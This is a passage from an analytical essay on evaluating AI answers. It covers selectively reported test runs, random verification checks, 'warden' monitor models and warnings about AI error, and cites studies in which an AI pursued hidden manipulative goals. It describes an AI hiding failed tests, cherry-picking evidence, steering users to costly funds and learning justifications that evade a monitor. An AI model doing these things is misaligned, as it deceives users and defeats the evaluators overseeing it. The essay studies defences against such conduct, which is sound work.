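Even the naive evaluator in the ten-try example can judge well if someone other than the sender chooses what she sees. In the table, her prior is 0.3 and her threshold is 0.5. She multiplies her odds by 4 for each favourable result and divides them by 4 for each unfavourable one.

| What she sees | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 |
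| One favourable result, chosen by the sender | 38 |
| One favourable result from the sender and one unfavourable result from an opponent | 73 |
| One result drawn at random | 80 |
| Three results drawn at random | 90 |
| All ten results | 99 |

An opponent who can read the sender's records nearly always finds an unfavourable result to set against the favourable one. The two results cancel out, so the evaluator keeps her prior belief and usually rejects the answer. The opponent stops the sender from misleading her, but she learns little, because about 89% of answers have at least one result of each kind, and this rate is the same for right and wrong answers. She does better with a single random result, and far better if the two sides can keep presenting results until she has seen all ten.

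Somebody has to define the list of tests for a random draw. If the system writes that list, it can fill it with tests that any answer would pass. The draw must also be outside the system's control, since a system that can redraw in private can still choose which tests to use.

If the sender discloses his whole search, no draw is needed, but the record must be complete. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows how much a sender can gain by keeping the number of attempts private. He can't fake results, but he doesn't have to report them, and under certain conditions he does as well as the prosecutor. Suppose the evaluator knows that he can run a test twice but sees only the result he chooses to show. He picks a test that every right answer passes and about 24% of wrong answers pass. Then 3/7 of wrong answers (about 43%) pass at least one of two independent runs, the same share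 as in the prosecutor's signal. He still gets his 60 approvals, even though the evaluator knows all this.

To prevent an AI system from hiding tests, software that the system can't edit would have to record every test the system runs, including abandoned ones. This is practical for commands and test results, but harder for ideas that a model considers and drops without running anything. The evaluator then has to read the record. If she asks an AI system to summarise it, that system becomes a new sender, because it selects what she sees. Even with a complete record, a sender can still fit an explanation to facts she already has.

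### Answers with parts she can check

An evaluator who can't check a whole answer may still be able to check a few parts of it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) draws on a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may be dishonest. The verifier chooses the questions partly at random, so the prover can't limit them to the sound parts of the answer.

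In the main example, an AI system proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, for instance that a certain speaker's two sessions don't overlap. She then draws requirements at random and checks each against the original records. She rejects the schedule at the first failure and accepts it after a set number of passes.

Let $d$ be the chance that a check exposes a false claim when she does it correctly, and $g$ the chance that she does it correctly. A false claim then survives $n$ checks with a probability of at most

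$$(1-gd)^n.$$

Zhang and colleagues use the same inequality that limits optional stopping to prove that this limit holds however the system adapts its answers. The limit doesn't depend on the evaluator's prior or on any model of the system's motives, both of which she would have to get right if she weighed justifications.

But reaching the limit can take many checks. If one of 100 requirements fails, a random check selects it 1% of the time. With $g = 0.9$, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks to reduce the chance of a false acceptance to 5%. It would be better to check each of the 100 requirements once, which would miss a single conflict only 10% of the time.

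Random checks work much better when one error affects many of the possible checks. To test a claimed product of two large tables of numbers (matrices), a reviewer can multiply both the claimed product and the original matrices by the same random column of zeros and ones. If the product is wrong, the results disagree at least half the time. Under assumed rates of human error, five such checks let through at most 3.3% of false claims, whereas multiplying the matrices by hand could let through 6.2%, because a long calculation gives people more chances to slip. However, the five checks guarantee acceptance of only 91% of true claims, compared with 94% for the single calculation. The comparison also depends on the assumptions, because if the long multiplication were somewhat easier for people, it would also meet the target of accepting at most 5% of false claims.

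Zhang and colleagues haven't tested the method on people, but they ran simulations in which one model questioned another without following the prescribed checks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers and 15% of its wrong ones unchanged. On the much harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones. Its acceptance therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 4.5 on the first set and 0.8 on the second, which suggests that questioning a system helps little when the questioner can't tell a good reply from a bad one.

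Many answers don't break into a list of checkable requirements. For example, an evaluator told that "the caching code is at fault" may not know what else would have to be true if this diagnosis were correct. She can test a proposed fix on random inputs, but a fix that fails on one input in ten thousand will pass twenty tests 99.8% of the time. Developers can make some answers easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024, cited by Zhang and colleagues) trained a model to produce solutions that a weaker model could verify, and found that people short of time could also check them more easily.

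### A second model that warns the user

A remedy that requires less of the evaluator is to have another AI system read the conversation and warn her. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 120 people who made decisions with an AI system's help, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In half the conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the user towards a fund with a high broker's fee. Some participants also had a "warden", a model that could send them private advice after each message but couldn't block anything.

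The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. The warden was a weaker model than the one it monitored, so the protection didn't depend on the user having a stronger AI. The effect was smallest in the hiring task, where it wasn't statistically significant.

The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, users made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often with the warden than without it. In the investment task, for instance, the warden sometimes flagged honest advice to maximise expected returns as possible manipulation.

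Whether the warden does more good than harm depends on how common manipulation is. It prevented 35 bad outcomes per 100 manipulative conversations and caused about 9 per 100 honest ones. If the two kinds of outcome are equally bad, the warden is a net benefit only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative. If falling for manipulation is ten times as bad as a bad outcome in an honest conversation, one in forty is enough.

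A warden is probably better at spotting pressure and one-sided advice than at noticing a missing fact. It sees the conversation but not the AI's private reasoning. A true remark about when the crashes began would look harmless to a warden that hadn't read the error logs. The AI in this study also hadn't been trained against the warden. If a developer rewarded approval while a warden was in place, training would favour justifications that the warden didn't flag.

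### Telling the evaluator that the system makes mistakes

The easiest remedy is to warn the evaluator that the system is sometimes wrong. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told everyone in two experiments that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", then tested whether further help made people better at finding the errors. Since everyone received the warning, the experiments can't isolate its effect, but they do show how often people still missed errors after being warned.

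In the first experiment, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, after chatting with GPT-3.5. The AI was right 75% of the time when asked directly. The participants were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Some participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the AI got wrong. The chance to earn a bonus for questioning the AI well made no significant difference.

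In the second experiment, 106 people read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received a list of points to look into, written by GPT-4. The group with the list got 73% right, compared with 74% for the group without it. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any part of an answer made people trust its conclusion. Offering later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this.

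These models are old, and a newer one might suggest better points to research. But even with better models, a general warning only gives the evaluator a rough idea of how often the system is wrong. It doesn't help her identify which answers are wrong. If she has to choose between two answers and knows only that the AI is right three times in four, her best policy is to accept its answer every time. The informed users in the chatbot simulations had better protection because they knew how the chatbot might select its evidence and could watch for signs of it.

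Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the same questions without seeing the AI's answers. They got 73% right, about the same as the others, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that an evaluator who can do some research could take the easy precaution of looking into the question before she reads the justification.
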